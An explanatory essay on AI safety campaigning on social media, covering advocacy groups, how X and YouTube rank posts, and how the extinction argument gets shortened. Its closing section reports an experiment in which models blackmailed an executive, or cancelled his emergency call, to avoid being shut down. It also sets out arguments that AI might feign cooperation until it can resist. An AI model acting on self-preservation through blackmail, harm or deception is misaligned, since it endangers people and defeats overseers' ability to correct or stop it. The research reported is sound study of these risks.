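# AI safety advocacy on social media: why it is hard and what has worked with general audiences

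## What advocates want the public to understand, and the steps a message must pass

AI safety advocacy is public campaigning to persuade people to take severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seriously and support measures against them. Until about 2023, advocates spoke mostly to researchers, officials and donors. Since then, and much more since 2025, they have posted their own videos on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X, and paid creators who have their own audiences there to cover the subject.

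### The argument

Advocates want the public to understand that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Advocates argue that a system that outmatches its makers and pursues something they did not intend could cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. The worst outcomes they warn about fall under existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes people's control over their future.

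Some campaigners state the last part more strongly than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is at the severe end. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that rushing ahead will very likely cause human extinction, mainly because technical understanding of alignment falls far short of what the task demands. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, describes the same race in its *Digital Media Accelerator*, a call for creators who want funding, but also lists the concentration of power in big technology companies among the topics it would fund. It offers "Tool AI" as an alternative, meaning controllable systems that help people without replacing them.

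A listener can reject this argument at several points. They may accept that companies want superintelligence but doubt that it will be built soon, or accept both and doubt that it would resist correction. Experts also disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 AI experts under a mandate from the governments that met at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), the report says loss of control could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Some experts call this implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* (2026).

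Surveys of AI researchers give different impressions depending on the question. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the framing of the question and think that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers what kept them up at night, few mentioned existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, which is very high for such an outcome, and still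 worry more about other problems from day to day.

This dispute also depends heavily on the word "imminent." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. These experts are denying that the danger is close, and someone can agree with them and still think the problem deserves years of preparation.

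### Who campaigns, and for what

The groups share most of the argument but want different things from the people who hear it. MIRI (2024) makes the plainest demand. Its communications strategy aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) everywhere in the world. Until governments are ready for that, MIRI asks them to install an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later if they decide to. MIRI does not want the shutdown to be permanent, and calls a future without smarter-than-human AI tragic.

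PauseAI, a volunteer movement that protests and lobbies, wants a global halt until developers know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control. It proposes a treaty and an international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, that would approve large training runs (PauseAI, 2024). Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if they could guarantee safety. Developers exceeded that threshold long ago, so the proposal would now cover many existing systems. The American branch, PauseAI US, also campaigns for federal and state safeguards.

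ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants national laws that prohibit superintelligence and international agreements modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons. It spends most of its effort meeting legislators one by one. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 of them by March 2026 and that more than 110 in the United Kingdom supported its campaign. To add public pressure, the group gives people online tools for writing to their representatives.

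In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The buy-in condition is unusual because it makes public consent part of the demand. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute added that AI tools could still do a great deal of good.

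80,000 Hours advises people on careers, and for years it has tried to recruit talented people to work on problems such as AI safety. In 2025 it started a YouTube channel, AI in Context, to reach viewers who would never have found its website. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, wants regulation and tries to build support for it by focusing on harms people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, scams, or damage to children and relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by foundation staff and co-authors, argues that worry about these harms can create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the catastrophic risks.

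Advocates have at least four aims: awareness, recruitment, regulation and a halt. The standard for a good video differs greatly among them. Recruitment can succeed if a few hundred of several million viewers change careers. Regulation requires voters who care enough for politicians to notice, but in Seismic's theory those voters need never have thought about extinction. MIRI believes a halt requires real understanding, because it expects legislators to bargain any law down to a weak compromise unless they grasp that their own children are at risk.

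### From elites to the public

AI safety advocates have only recently turned to mass audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that existential risk was real, and that the people trained through this effort found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

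MIRI spent most of the 2010s on technical research and on talking to people who might do it. By late 2020 its leaders judged that their main research push had largely failed. In 2023 the public's response to the argument surprised them. An article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI concluded that technical work would probably come too late and that governments might act if opinion shifted further. It added the general public to its intended audience because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

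Trippenbach and colleagues give a reason that has more to do with how lobbying works. It depends on salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. Drawing on earlier political research, they argue that when few voters rank an issue highly, elites and institutions settle it among themselves. They expect this to produce rules that favour speed over caution, because the technology lobby is powerful and the administration in Washington is sympathetic.

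The groups do not agree on what the public lacks. ControlAI describes an "awareness gap", in which most people, and most legislators, have never heard the argument. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* assumes nearly the opposite, that most people already want AI development to slow down, and blames competition between companies and countries, a weak sense of urgency, and the difficulty of taking in how bad things could get. Reaching more people is the remedy if they simply do not know, but another million views of the same warning may change very little if they already know and worry more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues think the second explanation fits better, because three years of prominent warnings have not produced mass mobilisation. Some of their evidence is thin, such as low numbers of web searches for "AI extinction", and their own organisations have an alternative strategy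 to promote, but the failure to mobilise is hard to dispute for the period they cover.

Some people in AI safety think campaigning to the general public is a mistake. On the field's discussion forums, they argue that researchers, investors and governments already know about the problem, and that a mass campaign will simplify the debate, poison it, and gain momentum that nobody can control. They cite environmentalism, where they say popular campaigning hardened into opposition to nuclear power. Had the issue been duller, they argue, the civil service might have produced semi-sensible policies.

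Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, dissented more mildly. In a note added to the chief executive's announcement of the new strategy, she said that the institute should keep substantial focus on research. She thought the field lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She contrasted these with "public-oriented comms using philosophical arguments". A reader of the same post worried that if campaigners rely entirely on the claim that alignment is very hard, and the next few years bring progress, or what looks to the public like progress, they will lose the credibility they need for any other warning.

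The lobbying argument is a fair answer to the first objection, since it gives a reason to doubt that a quiet process would produce sensible rules. It does not answer Thiergart's objection, because she asked for a different audience and better evidence, not for a quiet process. To address simplification, MIRI refuses to soften its message, puts the complications in a long online reference that accompanies a short popular book, and keeps arguing with technical audiences, who can hold it to a higher standard. These measures protect MIRI's own writing, but they do not control how other people present the message in their videos.

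### Six steps

Once a group has settled on its aim and made a video, a platform has to show it to someone, who then has to watch it, understand it, believe it, rank the problem as important, and act. Even if half the people at each step went on to the next, which is a generous guess, only one in 32 of those shown the video would act. The steps don't always happen in this order. People sign petitions because a friend did, and MIRI pictures a loop in which someone hears of the risk on a talk show, looks up a website, and then follows the institute on social media. But each step can fail on its own, and campaigners mostly have figures for the early ones because those are the only figures platforms supply.

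Whether a message is shown to people depends on the recommendation feed, a stream of posts or videos that software selects for each user by predicting what they will respond to. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single video that ControlAI paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million. Both promoted the same cause, and the creator's existing audience presumably explains most of the gap.

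The next step is for people to keep watching, which a view count doesn't measure. The usual measures are forms of engagement, meaning responses to a post such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. The first big video from AI in Context dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and on average a view covered 29 per cent of its length, according to 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos*. At most about 29 per cent of viewers could have seen the end, and only if all the others had left at once. Long videos tend to put their most emotional material and their request to the viewer at the end.

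The viewer then has to understand the argument, which means the video has to explain it. That video later passed 10 million views, but its makers at 80,000 Hours felt on reflection that they had talked around the central message, so they made another video to go through the whole argument at least once. Jargon is another obstacle. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told a room of creators that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to people outside the field. Without an explanation they can follow, audiences rely on films about killer robots and charismatic heroes, and Trippenbach and colleagues fear that they then associate the subject with superhero villains.

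A person may understand the argument and still not believe it. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for an episode of his programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. He has also interviewed an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the extinction argument. Yet he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all the points of view seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers can be left unpersuaded too, and view counts don't measure whether they were. That requires a message test, which is a survey or experiment that compares how people respond to different wordings or themes.

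A message must also persuade people who believe in the risk to treat it as a priority, because politicians can safely ignore a worry that voters rank low. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say loss of control concerns them, but that people in five countries put AI well below war, climate change and unemployment when asked about important problems.

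The final step, acting, usually requires a call to action, which asks the viewer to do one specific thing, such as email a representative. The conversion rate is the share of views that lead to the requested action. Because one person can act several times, a count of actions can be much larger than the number of people who acted. The 160,000 messages to legislators that ControlAI reported up to January 2026 came from a little over 30,000 people, or about five messages each.

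80,000 Hours has acknowledged the gap between getting views and getting people to act. When it published its figures, a reader who works in animal advocacy asked what the team was evaluating its videos for. The reader said views could measure awareness, but a campaign to get people to write to their representatives would need a different request and perhaps a different video. 80,000 Hours replied that the reader was basically right, and that it had no end metric yet and so did not know how much impact it was having.

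## How recommendation feeds decide which AI content people see

A platform holds far more posts than anyone could look at, so software chooses a few for each user. On YouTube, these recommendations lead to more viewing than channel subscriptions or searches do, according to YouTube's account of how its system developed. X shows users a ranked feed by default, but they can switch to a plain list of recent posts from the accounts they follow. Among the active American users recruited in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 76 per cent were on the ranked feed.

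### How X ranks posts

X gives the most detailed public description of how its feed ranks posts. The company first published its ranking code in 2023 and promised to keep it current. It did not, as Social Media Today noted when a new version came out in January 2026. X (2026) revised the accompanying description in May.

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches a record of what they recently liked, replied to and shared, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, which include recent posts from those accounts and posts from the rest of the platform. To find the posts from other accounts, it converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. It removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, that come from blocked accounts, or that contain muted words.

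For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Most of these are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, following the author, or simply lingering on the post. Others are signs of annoyance, such as muting, blocking or reporting the author. The software combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

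Score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the actions". Each weight is the number of points X assigns to an action, and it is negative for muting, blocking and reporting. The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the highest-scoring posts. Whatever the user does next goes into their history and affects the next ranking.

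The software may never even score a post about the alignment problem for someone whose history has nothing to do with AI, because the post probably won't match that history. Posts from accounts the person already follows are the exception, which is one good reason for campaigners to work with creators who have an audience. Repetition does not help much, because the software removes posts the user has seen and lowers the scores of authors who appear too often. Campaigners who want people to hear the argument several times need several different posts, preferably from different people.

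The list of actions also leaves out the outcomes that advocates ultimately care about. If a user read an explanation to the end, understood it, then closed the app and wrote to a representative, X would record only that they lingered on the post.

### How a careful explanation can lose

Suppose the software is choosing between two posts for the same user. One takes several paragraphs to explain why a capable AI system might resist being shut down. The other accuses the heads of AI companies of gambling with children's lives and laughing about it. The numbers in this table are invented, and it uses four actions instead of fifteen.

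| Action | Weight | Probability for the explanation | Probability for the angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 5% |
| Repost | 2 | 2% | 3% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Mute the author | −50 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The explanation scores (1 × 0.08) + (2 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.01) − (50 × 0.001) = 0.17. The angry post scores (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.05) − (50 × 0.004) = 0.41, so the user sees it first.

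The angry post ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it and four times as likely to mute its author. This is because the user is more likely to reply to it, and the formula counts a reply that calls the author an idiot the same as a thoughtful one. But if a reply counted for only four points, the two posts would tie at 0.11, and with any lower weight the explanation would rank first.

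X's current description omits the weights, so nobody outside the company can do this sum with current figures. In 2023, Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found an earlier set in a file that came with Twitter's code. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. On those figures, one reply counted for as much as 54 likes, a far bigger gap than in the invented example, and authors had a strong incentive to argue with people in their own comments. Negative feedback also had a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, so a post that annoyed enough people could still rank low. According to the same essay, platforms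 often change their weights, and Twitter had already revised the file once by the time the essay appeared. Advice on beating the ranking is therefore likely to go out of date quickly.

### How YouTube and TikTok differ

YouTube relies heavily on how long people watch. Its early system recommended whatever was popular, and later versions predicted what each user would click on. In 2011 the company realised clicks were misleading. For example, people who wanted footage of a tennis match would click on a promising title, find someone talking about the match in a bedroom, and leave. YouTube added watch time to the system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

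Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never answer a survey, so a model predicts what they would have answered. The system also uses likes, dislikes and shares. YouTube says the system follows no set formula, because the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer.

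This arrangement should suit long explanations better than X's does, provided that people click on them and keep watching. Whether people click depends largely on the title and thumbnail, which is why AI in Context tests them. YouTube tells creators that it uses both the average time people watch and the average percentage of the video they get through. If people leave a 40-minute video a quarter of the way through, it still averages ten minutes per view, while a one-minute clip that everyone finishes averages one. The long video does better on time but worse on percentage, and YouTube does not publish how it weighs the two.

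YouTube writes on its current help page that it judges each video on its own performance. If a creator takes money for a video on AI risk and it fails, that need not harm the channel, although frequent failures can. YouTube also recommends videos by comparing viewers with similar habits. If people who watch a particular history channel stay for its episode on AI, YouTube may recommend the episode to other history viewers. An advocacy group's own channel lacks this advantage if its only viewers already follow the subject.

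For news and information, YouTube partly overrides these signals. Human evaluators assess a video's accuracy, the expertise it needs and the speaker's reputation, and software copies their judgements across the site. YouTube promotes videos that score well and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, demotion led to a 70 per cent drop in the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube's examples of borderline claims are that the moon landing was a hoax and that orange juice cures cancer. A warning about AI from a well-known computer scientist is very different from these claims, but YouTube might treat the same warning as borderline if it came from an anonymous channel and included a fabricated quotation.

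Much less is public about TikTok. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes it as an almost purely algorithm-driven platform, so the accounts a person follows matter less than they do elsewhere. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites press reports from December 2021 that TikTok's software predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. TikTok can change its system at any time, so these descriptions may be out of date. If they still roughly hold, an unknown creator has a better chance of reaching strangers on TikTok than on the other two platforms, but a worse chance of reaching the same people again.

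### Links and advertisements

A call to action usually needs a link to a petition, a form or a longer explanation. Platforms have a motive to show such posts less, since the link takes the user elsewhere. The description that X published contains no rule against outside links, but posts with links may rank lower even without one. A user who follows a link early has less time to like, reply or watch, so a model that learns from past behaviour may predict less engagement for these posts. Without the weights, it is impossible to tell how large the effect is, or whether the points for a click make up for it.

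Advertisements on X do not have to compete with ordinary posts in the feed's ranking, because advertisers pay for placement and a separate part of X's software inserts the ads. The software also tracks which content is safe to place an ad beside. Platforms set their own rules for advertising on political and social issues, so a campaign can buy only the ads they agree to sell. A video that a group pays a creator to make appears as the creator's own work and still has to compete in the ranking.

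### What the ranking promotes

The invented example was based on the assumption that angry posts reach more people. Researchers have tested this on Twitter and X, where they can compare the ranked feed with the chronological one.

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The chronological list depends only on whom the user chose to follow, so comparing the two lists gives an idea of what the ranking adds. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and its hostility to the other political side, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

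Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores usually vary, and half of one is a sizeable difference in this kind of research.) The ranked tweets also expressed more anxiety, by 0.23, and more hostility to the other side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, though they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

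Asking people what they want only partly solves the problem. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from tweets the participant said they valued, anger and hostility fell. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the comparison covers a couple of weeks under a system that X has since replaced, but other work from the same period has similar findings. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examines which political accounts appeared in real users' feeds before Twitter became X. Accounts that posted more agitating material got more exposure in the ranked feed, as did accounts that got attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner. A paid verification badge made no difference.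 These are correlations, so accounts that post agitating material may differ in other ways that increase their exposure.

To see which kinds of account benefit from ranking, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred X users in the summer of 2023. The ranked feed contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one, 27 per cent more from political activists and about 22 per cent more from entertainment accounts. Its average post had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. For AI safety advocates, this suggests that a careful newspaper article about AI risk will reach fewer people on X than they would expect from the publisher's follower count, and that an activist or entertainer who talks about the article may do better.

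The evidence that hostile posts are more engaging is weaker than one might expect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes that researchers consider harmful to democracy, including hatred of the other party and opposition to cooperating with it. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. A browser extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feed.

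Neither change had a measurable effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. YouTube reports a similar result, saying that watch time on its site rose by half a per cent over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style videos. YouTube has an interest in making that claim, but the experiment on X does not rely on the platform's own account.

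These results may be consistent with the audit of Twitter, because the system changed between 2023 and 2024 and a post can be angry without expressing four antidemocratic attitudes. The results cast doubt on the common belief that platforms must choose between calmer feeds and profits, and give advocates some reason to think that a political post can do well without being vicious.

### Whether the ranking changes minds

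Campaigns need to change opinions as well as reach people, and feed ranking can affect both. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became more sceptical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less favourable to the Ukrainian president. These shifts are consistent with X's ranking, which promoted conservative posts at the time.

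Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. The researchers attribute this to users having followed conservative activists while using the ranked feed and still seeing their posts after the ranking was gone. They acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways their survey did not capture.

The change in priorities is the interesting result for AI safety advocates, because seven weeks of a different feed altered which problems people considered most important. But inflation and immigration were already familiar party issues, and the effect seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, who were already more open to the message. It is unclear whether a less familiar problem would gain importance in the same way. The persistence is also encouraging because it suggests that getting someone to follow an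 account may have more effect than getting them to watch one video.

The same experiment found no effect on affective polarisation (dislike of people in the other party), but Piccardi and colleagues found one. Participants who saw about 91 per cent fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw 23 per cent more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The results may differ because removing nearly all of one kind of post is a more targeted change than switching feeds. Participants also reported more anger and sadness when they answered questions inside a feed with more hostile posts, but not in the survey at the end. A frightening or infuriating post may therefore strongly affect someone's mood for a few minutes but have very little effect by the following week.

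These researchers all studied Twitter or X, and none of them separated posts about AI from other posts. Applying their results to AI content is therefore guesswork, especially for AI videos on YouTube or TikTok. My best guess is that AI safety posts that blame someone have an advantage over those that explain something, at least on X. Warnings of extinction may also benefit, since Twitter's ranking favoured anxious tweets too, but it favoured angry ones about twice as much.

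### What people see about AI on YouTube and TikTok

Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, a Substack newsletter analysis, gives a rough picture of the AI videos in circulation. It covers about 25,000 videos posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026, with more than two billion total views, and reports that content embracing AI beats content opposing it by three to one.

The researchers found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative views of AI. Software transcribed the speech, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, sorted the videos by stance and then by topic. The researchers checked samples by hand to set the thresholds. They prefer to call the two camps "adopters" and "resisters", because a video of someone using AI counts as adoption even if it expresses no opinion of it.

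The ratio depends heavily on that definition, because the largest group of adopter videos, 43 per cent, is memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas. Advice on careers and productivity makes up 25 per cent and creative tools 15 per cent. One reader objected that using AI to make a funny video is different from approving of AI. Without the memes and visual effects, the ratio would fall from 3:1 to about 1.7:1, assuming that the percentages and the ratio use the same basis.

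Free Systems weights its topics by views, but in one place it describes adopter videos as "outnumbering" resister videos, which sounds like a count of videos, so it is unclear which the ratio measures. It does not list its keywords, and a different list could easily produce a different ratio. It also does not give the split between the two platforms or describe any filter for country, even though it draws conclusions about Americans. The headline figure is better read as a sign that people see a lot of cheerful AI content than as a measure of how much they like AI. As one reader pointed out, a video with two million views counts as adoption even if its comment section is full of complaints about "AI slop".

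The topics of the resister videos are more useful to AI safety advocates:

| Topic | Share of resister content |
|---|---|
| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Job loss | 13% |
| General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

If the three-to-one ratio also applies to views, existential risk accounts for about 2 per cent of the views in the two camps together. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk are clips of famous people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist headlines call the "godfather of AI", or summaries of their opinions. Others are stranger, such as a TikTok warning that AI can be demonic. Opponents of AI art are better organised. They have their own hashtags, encourage people to commission human artists, and coordinate requests to remove AI-made content. Videos about job loss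 are often personal and frequently blame someone by name, such as Mark Zuckerberg, or "Silicon Valley tech bros" as a group.

These figures are not enough to conclude that the feeds suppress videos about existential risk, since creators may make fewer of them or make duller ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which AI videos each platform considered for a user and which it chose, as Milli and colleagues roughly did for tweets. Researchers at UC Davis are studying more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025 to learn who appears in them as an expert and how viewers respond. So far they have reported only that the videos are very diverse.

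## What is lost when the argument is made short

Viewers who learn about existential risk from clips and summaries often get only part of the argument. Some arguments lose little when shortened. "Smoking causes cancer" is enough to give a smoker a reason to stop, because everyone knows what smoking and cancer are, and the smoker doesn't need to know how smoke damages a cell. The case for existential risk can't be made that short, because its conclusion depends on several less familiar claims.

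### The steps, and what people object when one is missing

Advocates word the argument differently, but most versions depend on something like the six steps below. If a speaker skips a step, a listener is likely to raise the objection listed beside it.

| Step | Likely objection without it |
|---|---|
| Companies are building systems that pursue goals over many actions, as well as systems that answer questions | "It's only a chatbot." |
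| These systems may become far more capable than people | "We would outsmart it." |
| Developers train them by rewarding results, and can't be sure what goals they end up with | "Why would anyone program it to hurt us?" |
| Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and gain resources | "A machine has no survival instinct." |
| A capable system could foresee attempts to stop it, and behave well until they would fail | "Just switch it off." |
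| Companies are competing, and may build such a system before anyone solves these problems | "Nobody would be stupid enough to build it." |

"Just switch it off" is a sensible reply from someone who has heard only that AI may become dangerous. To answer it, the speaker has to explain that a system can't finish its task once it is off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever the task is. The listener may then say that a system that resisted would give itself away. The speaker has to add that a capable system would expect this and cooperate until resistance could succeed. This takes a minute or two with a patient listener. If a 40-second clip covers only the danger, viewers still have the objection and can't raise it with the speaker.

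Skipping steps also hides how uncertain the conclusion is. Suppose a viewer gives each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. That is a very high risk for a catastrophe, even though the viewer thinks the argument probably fails at some step. Someone who hears only the conclusion may assume that the speaker is certain of it and dismiss the argument for that reason.

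Superintelligence does not exist yet, so advocates cannot show footage of it. They have to describe experiments on weaker systems and then explain why the results might carry over. They also use ordinary words in unusual senses, and a clip is rarely long enough to define them. When researchers write that a model "wants" something, they usually mean that it acts in ways that tend to bring that thing about, and are not claiming that it has feelings.

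The films that audiences draw on to understand the argument help somewhat. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, which is close to what advocates fear. But people also remember the machines in these films as malicious and conscious, and the argument doesn't depend on AI being either.

### Inferential distance, five words and context collapse

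*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tries to explain why experts skip steps. *Inferential Distance*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts his essays, defines the term as the number of steps or concepts one person has to share before another can follow the point. Yudkowsky thinks people consistently underestimate this distance. He argues that our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared the same background knowledge, so someone who found an oasis could tell the others where it was without explaining what an oasis was. People still expect to be about one step apart, so an expert goes back one step when the listener needs several. The listener hears a claim that seems unsupported and decides that the expert is crazy.

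The essay's example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist will find this persuasive, because physicists have learned from the history of their field to value simple explanations. Most other people will find it mildly interesting at best. The essay has no data, and the part about our ancestors is speculation, but its advice does not depend on that part. A speaker should start from something the audience already accepts and lay out each step from there, which for AI risk means starting many steps before the conclusion.

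Raymond Arnold's *You Get About Five Words* (2019) argues that a message can contain less as its audience grows. If you talked to one person for three hours every workday, you could get through 4.3 million words in a year and answer questions as they came up. You might persuade ten people to read a few books, about 200,000 words in total. With a hundred people you get several blog posts, with a thousand you get one, and with thousands you get about five words.

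Arnold warns readers at the start that the numbers are made up or "sketchily sourced". *You get about how many words exactly* (2026) criticizes the claim as basically an assertion, since Arnold never explains why the limit is about five words or why it applies to thousands of people rather than hundreds or millions. He was also writing about coordination, which depends on what everyone in a large group will know when they act together. Individuals can take in much more. Viewers of the AI in Context video on AI 2027 watched about ten minutes of it on average, or about 1,000 words at Arnold's rate of 100 words a minute. But they won't all remember the same words, and a politician who hears from them will probably hear something closer to a slogan.

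The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has six words, which nearly fits Arnold's limit, but it gives the conclusion without the reasons. In the comments on Arnold's post, a reader suggests breaking an idea into blocks, each with a label of about five words that works reasonably well on its own. For instance, "It will see you coming" could be the label for the full reply to "just switch it off".

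Even a good label reaches people it was not meant for. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, use the term "context collapse" for the way Twitter merges several audiences into one. In person, people speak differently to an employer than to a friend. One example in the article is Stokely Carmichael, a Black Power advocate who used different styles for black and white audiences. On television he had to choose one style, and he alienated white viewers.

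Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and got 226 replies from 181 people. Some avoided any subject that might upset a parent, an employer or a follower. The sample was not meant to be representative, and the study is about how people present themselves, so applying it to technical arguments is a stretch. Still, a researcher who posts "the model schemed against us" for colleagues who know the experiment will also reach people who take it as a news report. Marwick and boyd also found that users often alter messages when they repost them, and that the reference to the original can disappear.

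### From the blackmail experiment to a clip

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an experiment that later reached millions of people in shortened form. Salib (2025) describes the set-up in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The researchers put 16 leading models from several companies in charge of email at simulated firms, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind.

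Five leading models, each from a different company, committed blackmail at rates of 79 to 96 per cent. None did so in control runs, where nobody threatened to replace the model.

The researchers then tried a more extreme scenario. Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and an automatic call to the emergency services went through the model, which could cancel it. On average, the models cancelled the call in about 60 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

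Salib, a legal scholar, takes these results very seriously but adds several caveats. The researchers designed the scenes so that the models had little choice but to accept shutdown or harm someone. He thinks that without the emails about Kyle's colleagues, many models would have tried persuasion first. The rates therefore don't predict how often an AI assistant in a real company would blackmail its manager. The models may also have guessed that the scene was fake, especially in the server room. Salib does not find this comforting, because models behaved better when they suspected a test. He also notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

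Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety YouTube channel Species, made a video of more than 13 minutes about the experiment. The video contains much of the argument, as the transcript in Playing in the World Game's blog post *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) shows. Spartz tells viewers that an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut one model's rate of blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent. He reports that the same model blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of runs when it believed it was in a test, and in 55 per cent when it believed the scene was real. He also explains how training can reward cheating and why a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown.

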